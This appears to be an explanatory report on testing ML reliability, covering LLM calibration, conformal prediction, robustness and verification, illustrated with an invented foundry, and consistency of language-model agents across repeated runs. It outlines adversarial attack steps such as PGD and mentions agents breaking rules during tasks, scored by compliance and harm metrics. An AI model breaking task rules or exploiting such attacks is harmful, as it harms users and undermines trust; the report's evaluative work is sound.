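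The corrected confidence stays accurate only while the data stay the same. On the foundry's normal line, 16% of held castings are defective, so a confidence fitted there is badly wrong for the bad batch of metal, where 83% of held castings are defective.

### Answering only when confident

Selective prediction turns confidence into a rule for when the component may decide alone:

1. Run the component on labelled cases that it has not seen in training, and record each confidence and whether the output was right.
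2. Pick a threshold, withhold every output below it, and compute the share of cases answered and the error rate among them.
3. Repeat for other thresholds and plot the error rate against the share answered.
4. Choose a point on the curve where the error rate is acceptable and people or a fallback can handle the withheld cases.
5. Check that threshold on fresh cases, because a point that looked best on the first set was probably a little lucky.

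The component that reports either 99% or 87% confidence has an error rate of 5% if it answers every case. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 90%, it answers 80% of cases with an error rate of 3%, and the withheld 20% contain 26 of the 50 errors. A threshold would withhold either all or none of the answers from the component that always reports 95%, and withholding a random fifth of them would leave its error rate at 5%.

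The foundry could not withhold a fifth of its castings, since that is 2,000 in 10,000 and the bench can take only 600. The classifier already sends it 590, which leaves room for ten more. Withholding the ten least confident releases would solve the foundry's problem if they included all five missed defects, whereas ten releases picked at random would almost certainly include none. AUROC averages over all pairs, so it doesn't show which of these outcomes is closer to the truth. The foundry has to look at the end of the curve where no more than ten releases are withheld.

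Using a high threshold also assumes that the most confident outputs are the safest. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that almost all the language models it tested on filling gaps in proofs had their largest calibration errors at high or very high confidence. A threshold near the top would be unsafe for most of them. GPT-5.2 had the lowest calibration error at the highest confidence level, 0.008, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.05. Gemini 3.1 had an error of 0.12.

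### How well language models are calibrated

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces, and users can also ask it to state its confidence in words, but the two can differ. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that users rely on the stated confidence because they see only the text. They found no calibration results in developers' reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also write that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score, and that this incentive makes calibration worse.

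*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that the models stated an average confidence of 88% but answered 79% of questions correctly. The gap depended strongly on difficulty. In one test, the models were given a person's sex and minimum age, and had to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% on average, and the real probability was 9.6%. For twenty years, they stated 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%. A harder mix of questions would therefore have produced an overall gap larger than nine points, and a component that looks calibrated on an ordinary test set may be overconfident on the hardest questions. Models trained to reason at length were much better calibrated on the age-at-death test,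 with a mean calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others, but all 11 models date from 2025 or earlier.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private four-choice questions to 15 somewhat newer models. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would earn an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came out best, both at 0.103. The study stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, but its score is the same as the winner's to three decimals. Claude Opus 4.6 was also underconfident on all four types of question. A better argument for measuring calibration separately is that several models did worse than random guessing on the Brier score despite reasonable accuracy.

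Calibration can be far worse at the edge of a model's ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometry that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. They removed 13 problems that were already solved or badly posed. On the remaining 87, the model's mean stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved only 9 (10.3%). Its calibration error was 0.513 and its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Stating 10% for every problem would have given a Brier score of about 0.093.

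The selection of problems probably explains part of this gap, since an overestimate could put a problem on the list while an underestimate kept it off. The model's probabilities were still somewhat useful for ranking. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. AUROC was 0.714, but with only nine successes the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. Someone with a limited budget could reasonably start at the top of such a list, but shouldn't plan on 60% of the problems being solved. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found better calibration in recent agents but no consistent gain in discrimination, so ranking may also be harder to improve than calibration.

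### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. Suppose the foundry's classifier gives probabilities for "sound", "porous" and "cracked", and the foundry accepts an error rate α of 10%.

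1. It sets aside n = 999 labelled castings that the classifier has never seen.
2. For each one, it computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which is the 900th smallest. Say this is 0.80.
4. For a new casting, it outputs every label whose score would be at most 0.80, that is, every label with a probability of at least 20%.

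If the component gives a casting 97% for "sound", the set is {sound} and the gate releases the casting. If it gives 70% for "sound", 25% for "porous" and 5% for "cracked", the set is {sound, porous} and the casting goes to the bench.

The coverage theorem states that the set C contains the correct label Y of a new input X with probability

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

provided that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The reason is simple. The new casting's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it is among the 900 smallest with a probability of 90%, and then the set contains the correct label. The argument never mentions the quality of the model. A bad model has the same guarantee, but its sets may be so large that they are useless.

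The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over castings. With 1,000 calibration cases, the coverage a user gets is typically between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates.

Coverage is also an average over kinds of castings. Since 99% of the foundry's castings are sound, outputting {sound} every time would give 99% coverage while missing every defect. The foundry should therefore calibrate on defective castings separately. With α at 5%, the rule in step 3 works with as few as 19 of them and sets the threshold at the worst score. But by the formula that Angelopoulos and Bates give for the spread of coverage, there is then a 38% chance that fewer than 95% of defective castings get the correct label in their set. With 59 defective castings and the threshold still at the worst score, that chance falls to 5%. The foundry needed the same number of defects to support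 a recall of 95% in an ordinary test, so conformal prediction does not reduce the amount of data it needs.

Suppose the sets cover 95% of the castings from four moulds and 70% of those from a fifth, and that each mould makes a fifth of the castings. The average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, as the theorem requires, but a buyer of parts from the fifth mould gets only 70%. The plant can fix this by calibrating separately for each mould, because it knows which mould each casting came from. It cannot extend this fix to guarantee coverage for every individual input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts proofs that, for numerical predictions, a method with such a guarantee and no assumptions about the data would have to output intervals of infinite expected length.

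The guarantee no longer holds when the data are not exchangeable. If the fifth mould's share of production rises from 20% to 50%, coverage falls to 82.5%, even though the classifier is unchanged. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports the same kind of failure after changing only how common each class was in the test data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrated on 1,000 clean ImageNet pictures and tested on corrupted versions of the other 49,000. Split conformal prediction lost coverage in this test too, while methods that allow for a shift of a preset size kept more of it. But a larger allowance means larger sets, and all the methods got worse as the corruption became more severe.

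If only the mix of inputs has changed, and the foundry knows how, it can weight its calibration castings to match the new mix, giving those from the fifth mould a weight of 2.5 and the others 0.625. If a new alloy makes harmless scratches look like the old cracks, weighting can't help, and the foundry has to label new castings and calibrate again.

### Inputs unlike the training data

If the camera photographs a glove that somebody dropped on the conveyor, the classifier may well call it a sound casting with 99% confidence, because its probabilities have to add up to 100% over the labels it has. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, 2023) lists the detection of such inputs as a separate property, with extreme weather and sensor faults as examples for a self-driving car. Corso and his colleagues found little correlation between their reliability metrics,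 so better calibration doesn't automatically improve this detection.

A detector needs a threshold and a score for how strange an input is, such as its distance from the nearest training pictures. Angelopoulos and Bates set the threshold with the conformal method. They score n ordinary pictures, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and flag any new picture that scores above the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α). The chance of flagging an ordinary picture is then at most α. If α is 1%, the detector could send 100 of 10,000 ordinary castings to a bench with room for ten. If α is 0.1%, the flagged castings would fit, but calibration requires at least 999 ordinary pictures.

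The bound covers only false alarms. A detector that assigned its scores at random would also meet it, but would catch only about one glove in a thousand. To estimate the catch rate, the foundry has to photograph gloves, oily lenses and any other problems its engineers can think of, and the estimate will apply only to those cases.

Some questions in *ConfidenceBench* have answers that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst-calibrated of the 15 models tested, was slightly underconfident on these questions. It was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from well-known books, which look like questions it can answer.

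## How robustness to changed inputs is measured

Images from a camera above a conveyor change when the lamps dim, when fingerprints get on the lens, or when the plant buys a second camera from another maker. Testers ask three separate questions about changed inputs: how well the component performs when ordinary wear degrades them, how well it performs when they come from a new source, and how badly it could perform if someone chose the worst change within a set limit. The answers can differ enormously for the same network.

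### Noise, blur and dim light

In a corruption test, testers degrade labelled pictures in software at several strengths, keep the labels, and recompute accuracy at each strength. The foundry would compute recall and the false-alarm rate instead. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used random noise on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, adding a random amount to every pixel value on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). An ordinary network got 94.85% of the clean photographs right. On noisy copies of the photographs it had got right, it was still right 97.64% of the time when the noise was at most 0.03 either way, 76.19% at 0.08, 61.65% at 0.10 and 47.07% at 0.12. Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, did more damage, leaving the network right on only 30.6% of them at the 0.12 setting.

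The four results for uniform noise average 71%, which matches none of the four results. A useful average would weight each strength by how often it occurs in use. The test also covers only the corruptions that its designers thought to program. For example, software may darken a picture evenly, while an ageing lamp on the left of the conveyor darkens only the left side. On a real line, a dim lamp and a greasy lens can also occur together.

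### A new source of inputs

A shift test measures accuracy on real, newly labelled inputs from a new source and compares it with accuracy on the old source. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan trained small image networks on German road signs and also tested two of them on Belgian and Chinese signs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the results. One network scored 96.45% on the German signs, 88.17% on the Belgian and 81.50% on the Chinese. The other scored 95.28%, 87.78% and 83.90%, so it was slightly less accurate than the first on German signs but more accurate on Chinese ones.

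The cause of the drop is hard to identify because the Chinese score covers a different mix of signs as well as different designs and cameras. Only 15 of the 43 German sign classes also occur in the Chinese collection. When the foundry buys its second camera, it can avoid this problem by photographing the same castings with both cameras, so that any difference in the results must come from the cameras. It will still need enough defective castings to measure recall, and a good result for the second camera is weak evidence about the next one.

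### The worst change within a limit

The third question needs a precise definition of "nearby". Let f be the classifier and x a picture. The classifier is locally robust at x, for a distance limit ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a change to an input is small only relative to a chosen distance. The maximum distance, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. With a limit of ε = 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, every value may move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The Euclidean distance, written ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so one large change can count as much as thousands of tiny ones.

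A classifier that releases every casting is locally robust everywhere, since its output never changes. Testers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the classifier is right on both the original picture and every x′ within the limit. A nearby picture that it gets wrong is an adversarial example. Even a robust accuracy of 100% would cover only pictures close to typical ones, and typical pictures do not include gloves. Nor would it rule out tampering with the training data, which requires other tests.

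Nobody can try every x′. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, put the number of neighbours of a single handwritten digit, 28 by 28 pixels in size, at more than 10^200. Testers search with attacks instead. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from the picture or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error.
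3. Move every value a small step in the harmful direction.
4. Pull back any value that has left the permitted range, and repeat, for example 10 or 20 times.

When an attack finds a wrong output, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that picture, but an adversarial example may exist even if the attack finds nothing. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and can be far higher. One network in PRBench was trained with CVaR, a method that tries several random changes to each training picture and concentrates on the most harmful. It scored 41.79% under PGD with 10 steps and 33.45% with 20. It scored 0% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, so a tester who used only PGD would have wrongly reported about a third of the pictures as safe.

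### Proving that no bad input exists

Formal verification computes bounds on the output for all permitted inputs at once. For example, a toy network might have a single input, the brightness b, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and two hidden units, u = max(0, b − 0.5) and v = max(0, 0.5 − b). Its answer is right whenever its output, 0.15 − u − v, is above zero. Each unit can reach 0.1, so the crudest lower bound on the output is 0.15 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.05. This bound is too low to prove that the answer is always right, because the two units can't both reach 0.1 at the same brightness.

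The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If b is at least 0.5, v is zero, and if b is below 0.5, u is zero. The output is at least 0.05 in both cases, so the network is right at every brightness in the range, including untested ones. Real verifiers start with better bounds, but they also have to split on units that may be on or off, and 30 such units can mean 2^30 cases, or about a billion.

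Ladner and colleagues ran 13 verification tools in the 2026 competition. Each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool earned points by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The main track had 24 sets of tasks, up from 16 the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. These are some of the networks:

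| Task | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | fully connected | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | fully connected | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small photographs | vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Small photographs | residual convolutional | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072–9,408 |
| Lattice networks, built for fast verification | fully connected | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
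| Generated road scenes | convolutional, vision transformer | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | convolutional | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest lattice network has 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input range into small squares. The 18 tasks for VGG-16 range from changing one pixel to changing all of them. Each set of tasks was worth at most 100 points, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344 out of 2,400, so it must have solved some of the VGG-16 tasks. The score does not show whether it solved them with proofs or counterexamples.

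Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, are much harder to verify. The two vision transformers in the table have only two or three layers, and they classify 60% and 62% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. In the sentence task, a language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the tools verify only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. Checking how the whole system handles reworded requests still requires running it on them, as testers of agents do.

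α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That is not the share of practical problems it could solve, because the people who proposed the tasks also chose the networks and limits. A deliberately simple tool solved 46%.

A run on six convolutional networks, with 10,000 test pictures each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, gives a better indication of the computing time needed. α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided. One network classified 83.54% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The tool proved 66.04% of the pictures robust at ε = 2/255 and ran out of time on 6.58%, so the network's robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. A wider version of the same network classified 85.37% of the clean pictures correctly, with 60.28% proven robust and 14.33% undecided. Its robust accuracy lies between 60.3%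 and 74.6%, so either network could be the more robust one.

A proof is also reliable only if the program that produced it is. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Vibecheck, which an AI coding assistant wrote under the direction of a team at Stony Brook University, took two months to develop. It came second and has no such answer on record. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but computers round their results. An input very close to the boundary can stop being a counterexample when the network runs on different software.

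### A certificate from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the search through cases by certifying an averaged version of the network, called the smoothed classifier. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes the method as replacing the single prediction with an average over randomly changed inputs. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the original network on each copy, and outputs the most frequent answer.

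Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer. If somebody moves the picture by a Euclidean distance r, the noisy copies of the new picture largely overlap with those of the old one, so p can fall only gradually. In the worst case it falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The answer keeps its majority as long as this value is above 50%, which is the case for every r below the certified radius

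R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so R is 0.25 × 2.326, or about 0.58. If the input changes by 0.3, the model still gives the original answer on at least 87% of the noisy copies. If the input changes by 0.58, that share may fall to half.

Testers estimate p from a sample of noisy copies. If 299 copies all get the same answer, testers can be 95% confident that p is at least 99%, by the same calculation that required 59 defects out of 59 for a recall of 95%. About 3,000 unanimous copies are needed to show with the same confidence that p is at least 99.9%, which raises the radius only to 0.77. Because p is estimated, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. The foundry's component has 200 milliseconds per casting, which leaves 0.67 milliseconds for each of 299 runs unless it can do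 many of them at once.

### What a distance in pixel values does not capture

Suppose the foundry's pictures are 200 by 200 pixels in greyscale, with 40,000 values each. (These numbers are invented, like the rest of the foundry's.) A radius of 0.58 allows every pixel to change by 0.0029, less than one of the 255 steps. If the lamps dim and every pixel gets darker by 0.05, the distance is 0.05 × 200 = 10, or 17 times the certified radius. The certificate doesn't cover this change, even though an inspector would hardly notice it.

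A hairline crack 60 pixels long and one pixel wide, 18 steps darker than the metal around it, changes the picture by a distance of only about 0.55. If the smoothed classifier releases the sound casting with a certified radius of 0.58, it is guaranteed to release the same casting with the crack, which is a dangerous failure. A distance limit makes sense only if no change within it alters the correct label, and somebody who knows castings has to check that.

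Some of the competition's tasks use physically meaningful changes instead of pixel distance. One set uses pictures from a camera that has moved slightly, but only by tiny amounts, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A conveyor probably shakes the foundry's camera by more than that. Another set uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks the classifier on a range of them. The resulting proof is relevant only if the generated digits look like the slanted digits that people write.

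### Probabilistic robustness

Robust accuracy counts a picture as a failure even if only one of its 10^200 neighbours gets the wrong output. Probabilistic robustness is the share of nearby inputs with the right output:

PR(x) = P(f(x + δ) = y),

where y is the correct label and δ is a random change from a chosen distribution, of at most a set size γ. This is the definition in PRBench. Zhao compares f(x + δ) with f(x) instead of with y, so by his definition a classifier that is consistently wrong about a picture counts as perfectly robust there.

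Zhao argues that this measure suits reliability and safety, because in benign environments it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold. Worst cases matter more for security, where an attacker looks for them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that a model can need arbitrarily many examples to learn to be right on every nearby input, but needs no more than in ordinary training to learn to be right on most of them.

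The main objection is that bad inputs can be rare but still easy to find. The ordinary network in PRBench stayed correct on 97.64% of noisy copies at the 0.03 setting, but scored 0% under AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks. Geometry explains much of the difference. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and random noise spreads across all of them, so typically only about 1/55 (1/√3,072) of its Euclidean length lies in any given direction. An attacker can put the whole change into the direction that leads to a wrong answer.

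Input changes can be systematic even without an attacker. Suppose 1% of noise patterns make the foundry's classifier miss a certain kind of crack. If the noise is different in every picture, it causes the classifier to miss one such crack in 100, but if a sensor fault makes one of the bad patterns permanent, the classifier misses every such crack until somebody replaces the camera. The foundry's measurement of probabilistic robustness was correct for noise that varies between pictures, but it no longer applies.

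Much therefore depends on the distribution of δ, and testers rarely know it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object that a badly chosen distribution can understate the risk. Zhao is one of the authors, so this criticism comes from inside the camp. They search a whole set of distributions for the one with the lowest score, and prove that

worst-case score ≤ conservative score ≤ ordinary probabilistic score,

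provided that the ordinary score uses a distribution from the set. If the set contains every possible distribution, the conservative score equals the worst-case score, because one distribution puts all its probability on the worst input. Testers still have to decide which distributions are plausible, but they no longer have to bet on a single one.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

PRBench compares training methods by adversarial and probabilistic robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models with 10 architectures on 7 datasets, and measured clean accuracy, accuracy under four attacks, probabilistic robustness under several kinds of noise, and training time. They conclude that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered by attacks, generally beats methods designed for probabilistic robustness, even on probabilistic robustness.

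That conclusion depends on which pictures each score counts. PRBench computes probabilistic robustness only over pictures that the network classified correctly before noise was added, but it computes accuracy under attack over all pictures. Multiplying the probabilistic score by clean accuracy gives the share of all noisy pictures that the network classifies correctly, or slightly less, because noise occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one. The table gives this product for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise.

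| Training method | Clean accuracy | Stays right, noise 0.03 | Right on all pictures, noise 0.03 | Right on all pictures, noise 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 44.6% | 0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 66.4% | 0% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 98.67% | 88.7% | 61.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 46.34% |
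| Adversarial (KL-PGD variant) | 87.55% | 99.63% | 87.2% | 82.9% | 44.77% |

Zhang and colleagues leave misclassified pictures out of PRBench's measure because staying wrong under noise isn't meaningful robustness. By that measure, adversarial training is ahead at the 0.03 setting. If all pictures count, training with uniform noise is about ten points better than PGD training, and even the ordinary network is nine points better. Adversarial training does help at 0.12, where the ordinary network's accuracy drops sharply. But a network trained with Gaussian noise matches PGD training at that strength, with about 79.6% of all pictures right, and has a clean accuracy of 93.32%. Counting misclassified pictures as zero would still give no credit for staying wrong, and it would show the lost accuracy.

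PGD training more than triples the error rate on clean pictures, from 5.15% to 16.17%. The foundry's bench has room for only ten more castings in 10,000, so a tripled false-alarm rate would overwhelm it, and few people have a motive to attack a conveyor camera. A bank that reads photographed cheques might well accept a higher error rate, because fraudsters have a motive and time to search for a picture that fools the model.

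Robustness on training pictures is also a poor guide to robustness on new ones. The PGD-trained network's accuracy under a 20-step attack was 25 percentage points higher on its training pictures than on the test pictures. Each pass through the data took ten times as long in PGD training as in ordinary training.

### A guarantee for a random neighbour

Mu and Lim use every test picture to measure tower robustness, the probability that a classifier is right on a random neighbour of a random input. They criticise earlier probabilistic scores for depending on two settings that the tester chooses, since generous settings can make a network look better. The settings are κ, the share of wrong neighbours that a picture may have and still pass, and α, the accepted chance of error in the test.

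Their method runs the network on random neighbours of each picture. A picture passes if an exact binomial test rejects, at level α, the hypothesis that more than a share κ of its neighbours get the wrong output. If a share q of the pictures pass, then

tower robustness ≥ (1 − κ)(q − α) / (1 + α).

The fraction (q − α) / (1 + α) allows for pictures that passed by luck. On the rest, the classifier labels at least a share 1 − κ of the neighbours correctly. The derivation contains a sign error, and the denominator should be 1 − α. Correcting it raises the bound, so the published bound still holds but is looser than necessary.

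Generous settings no longer help the tester, because they lower the published bound. With both settings at 10%, the bound cannot exceed 74%, even if every picture passes. With both at 1% and 95% of pictures passing, it is 92%, but a picture then needs at least 459 random neighbours, all classified correctly, to pass. The bound ignores sampling error in q, but with the 10,000 test pictures that Mu and Lim used, that error is at most about one percentage point either way.

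One study tested six training methods on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, CVaR had the highest lower bound, over 90.6%, followed by PGD training with slightly more than 80%. A network trained to make formal proofs easier had one of the lowest bounds, even when its proofs were combined with the probabilistic test. PRBench's probabilistic score ranks PGD training above CVaR, but when all pictures are counted, CVaR gets 88.7% and PGD training 83.5% at almost the same noise limit, which matches the first study's order. Both figures describe random changes only, and an attacker could still bring the CVaR network in PRBench down to 0%.

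## How consistently language-model agents perform across repeated runs

A robustness test changes the input and checks whether the output is still right. A language-model agent can also produce different results when the input stays the same. A customer who sends the same request twice may get a refund the first time and a refusal the second.

### Why the same request can end differently

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) says that the word "agent" has no standard definition in AI. The agents that testers usually compare are language models running in a loop. A program called the scaffold sends the model a request and a list of tools, such as a database search or a refund function. The model replies with a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

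Suppose the foundry in our invented example has an agent that handles complaints. When a customer reports a cracked casting, the agent looks up the serial number, reads the inspection record, checks the contract, and then issues or refuses a credit.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software usually picks a piece at random according to these probabilities, so the output can vary between runs. With many models, users can set the temperature to zero so that the software always picks the most probable piece. Rabanser and colleagues list several reasons why the output can still vary. One is that computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 each time. Adding the two fours first gives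 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server that processes many users' requests in one batch may add numbers in a different order when the batch is larger, and the order can also change with the timing of its parallel calculations.

These tiny differences matter only when two continuations are almost equally probable, but a long task gives many chances for that to happen. Once one run has opened the contract and another has opened the inspection record, they have different information and can easily end differently.

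### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe what happens over k runs of the same task. If the agent succeeds with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one run succeeds, and

pass^k = p^k, the chance that all of them succeed.

Testers average each measure over tasks. Two agents with the same average success can differ widely:

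| | Agent A: always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | Agent B: succeeds 90% of the time on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 90% | over 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |

If eight customers send the foundry the same complaint, agent B handles all eight correctly only 43% of the time. Agent A gets either all eight right or all eight wrong.

Agent A is easier to manage, because the foundry can find out in testing which complaints it gets wrong and give those to a clerk. Agent B's failures aren't confined to particular complaints, so the foundry can't do the same with B. But B is the better choice where a success can be detected, because it can try again after a failure. A programming agent, for example, can run its code against a set of tests, and two attempts by B include at least one success 99% of the time. The foundry can't do this with credits,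 because the agent has no way to detect that it has wrongly refused one.

A tester who has run a task several times can estimate pass^k as the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Using the observed 80% success rate as p in the formula p^k gives 64%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

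### Scoring consistency

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by running each task several times, finding the share p of its runs that succeed, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. Agent A, which either always succeeds or always fails on any given task, scores 1.00. Agent B, which succeeds in 90% of runs on every task, scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. Consistent failure counts as much as consistent success, so an agent that failed every run of every task would also score 1.00.

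This happens with real agents too. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, one of the study's detailed result pages, gives an accuracy of 20.5% on 26 customer-service tasks and an outcome consistency of 0.761. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a much higher accuracy, 60.3%, but a similar consistency, 0.795. The figures fit three runs per task. A task with mixed results would then have a consistency of 1/9, so we can work out the task counts from the averages. Claude 3 Haiku got the same result on all three runs of 19 tasks, and it failed every run on at least 16 of these. GPT-5.2 got the same result on all three runs of 20 tasks. It solved 12 or 13 of the 26 tasks on every run and 18 or 19 at least once, so its pass^3 is 46% or 50% and its pass@3 is 69% or 73%.

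The paper reports five runs of each of the 26 tasks, but no whole number of successes in 130 runs comes to 60.3%. Three runs of each task would fit, since 47 successes in 78 runs is 60.3%. Fewer runs inflate the outcome consistency score. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but it averages 0.33 with three runs and 0.20 with five. Princeton's *Benchmark*, an earlier leaderboard for the same tasks, lists an accuracy of 83.1%, which fits five runs but not three. If the current results still mix three and five runs, small differences in outcome consistency between agents mean little.

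Older figures for outcome consistency cannot be compared with current ones because the formula has been corrected. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the old formula gave a task zero unless its runs all succeeded or all failed, a mistake that readers pointed out. An agent that solved a task four times out of five scored zero, but the corrected formula gives 0.36.

### Twelve metrics for 15 models

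Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics in the study, which Rabanser and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was the 165-question validation set of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants whose questions call for web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The second was τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the correct state.

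Besides the repeated runs, the researchers used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task, injected faults into 20% of tool calls, and changed date formats and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to check the run records for broken rules. The table gives the range of each score across the 15 agents, using averages over the two benchmarks from the Princeton tracker. For every score, higher is better.

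| Dimension | Metric | Calculation | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | outcome | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks | 0.55–0.87 |
| | mix of actions | 1 − divergence between two runs' action frequencies | 0.77–0.90 |
| | order of actions | 1 − edit distance between two runs' action sequences | 0.58–0.78 |
| | resources | exp(−relative spread of cost, time and calls) | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | faults | accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
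| | environment | the same ratio with changed formats and tools | 0.82–1.00 |
| | rewording | the same ratio with paraphrased tasks | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | calibration | 1 − expected calibration error | 0.36–0.93 |
| | discrimination | AUROC of the stated confidence | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier | 1 − Brier score | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | compliance | share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
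| | harm | 1 − average severity where the agent broke a rule | 0.39–0.88 |

The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and attribute it to weak planning. Part of the gap between the two may come from the metrics. For example, if an agent searches, reads and answers in one run, and does the same in another run with one extra search at the start, the two runs score about 0.98 for similarity in the mix of actions and 0.75 for similarity in their order, although the agent searched, read and answered in that order both times.

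The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so that sampling would not cause the variation. Providers don't offer this setting for the six reasoning models among the 15, so the researchers kept the defaults for those. Some of the variation in those six may therefore come from sampling, which makes their consistency harder to compare with that of the other nine.

### How much reliability has improved

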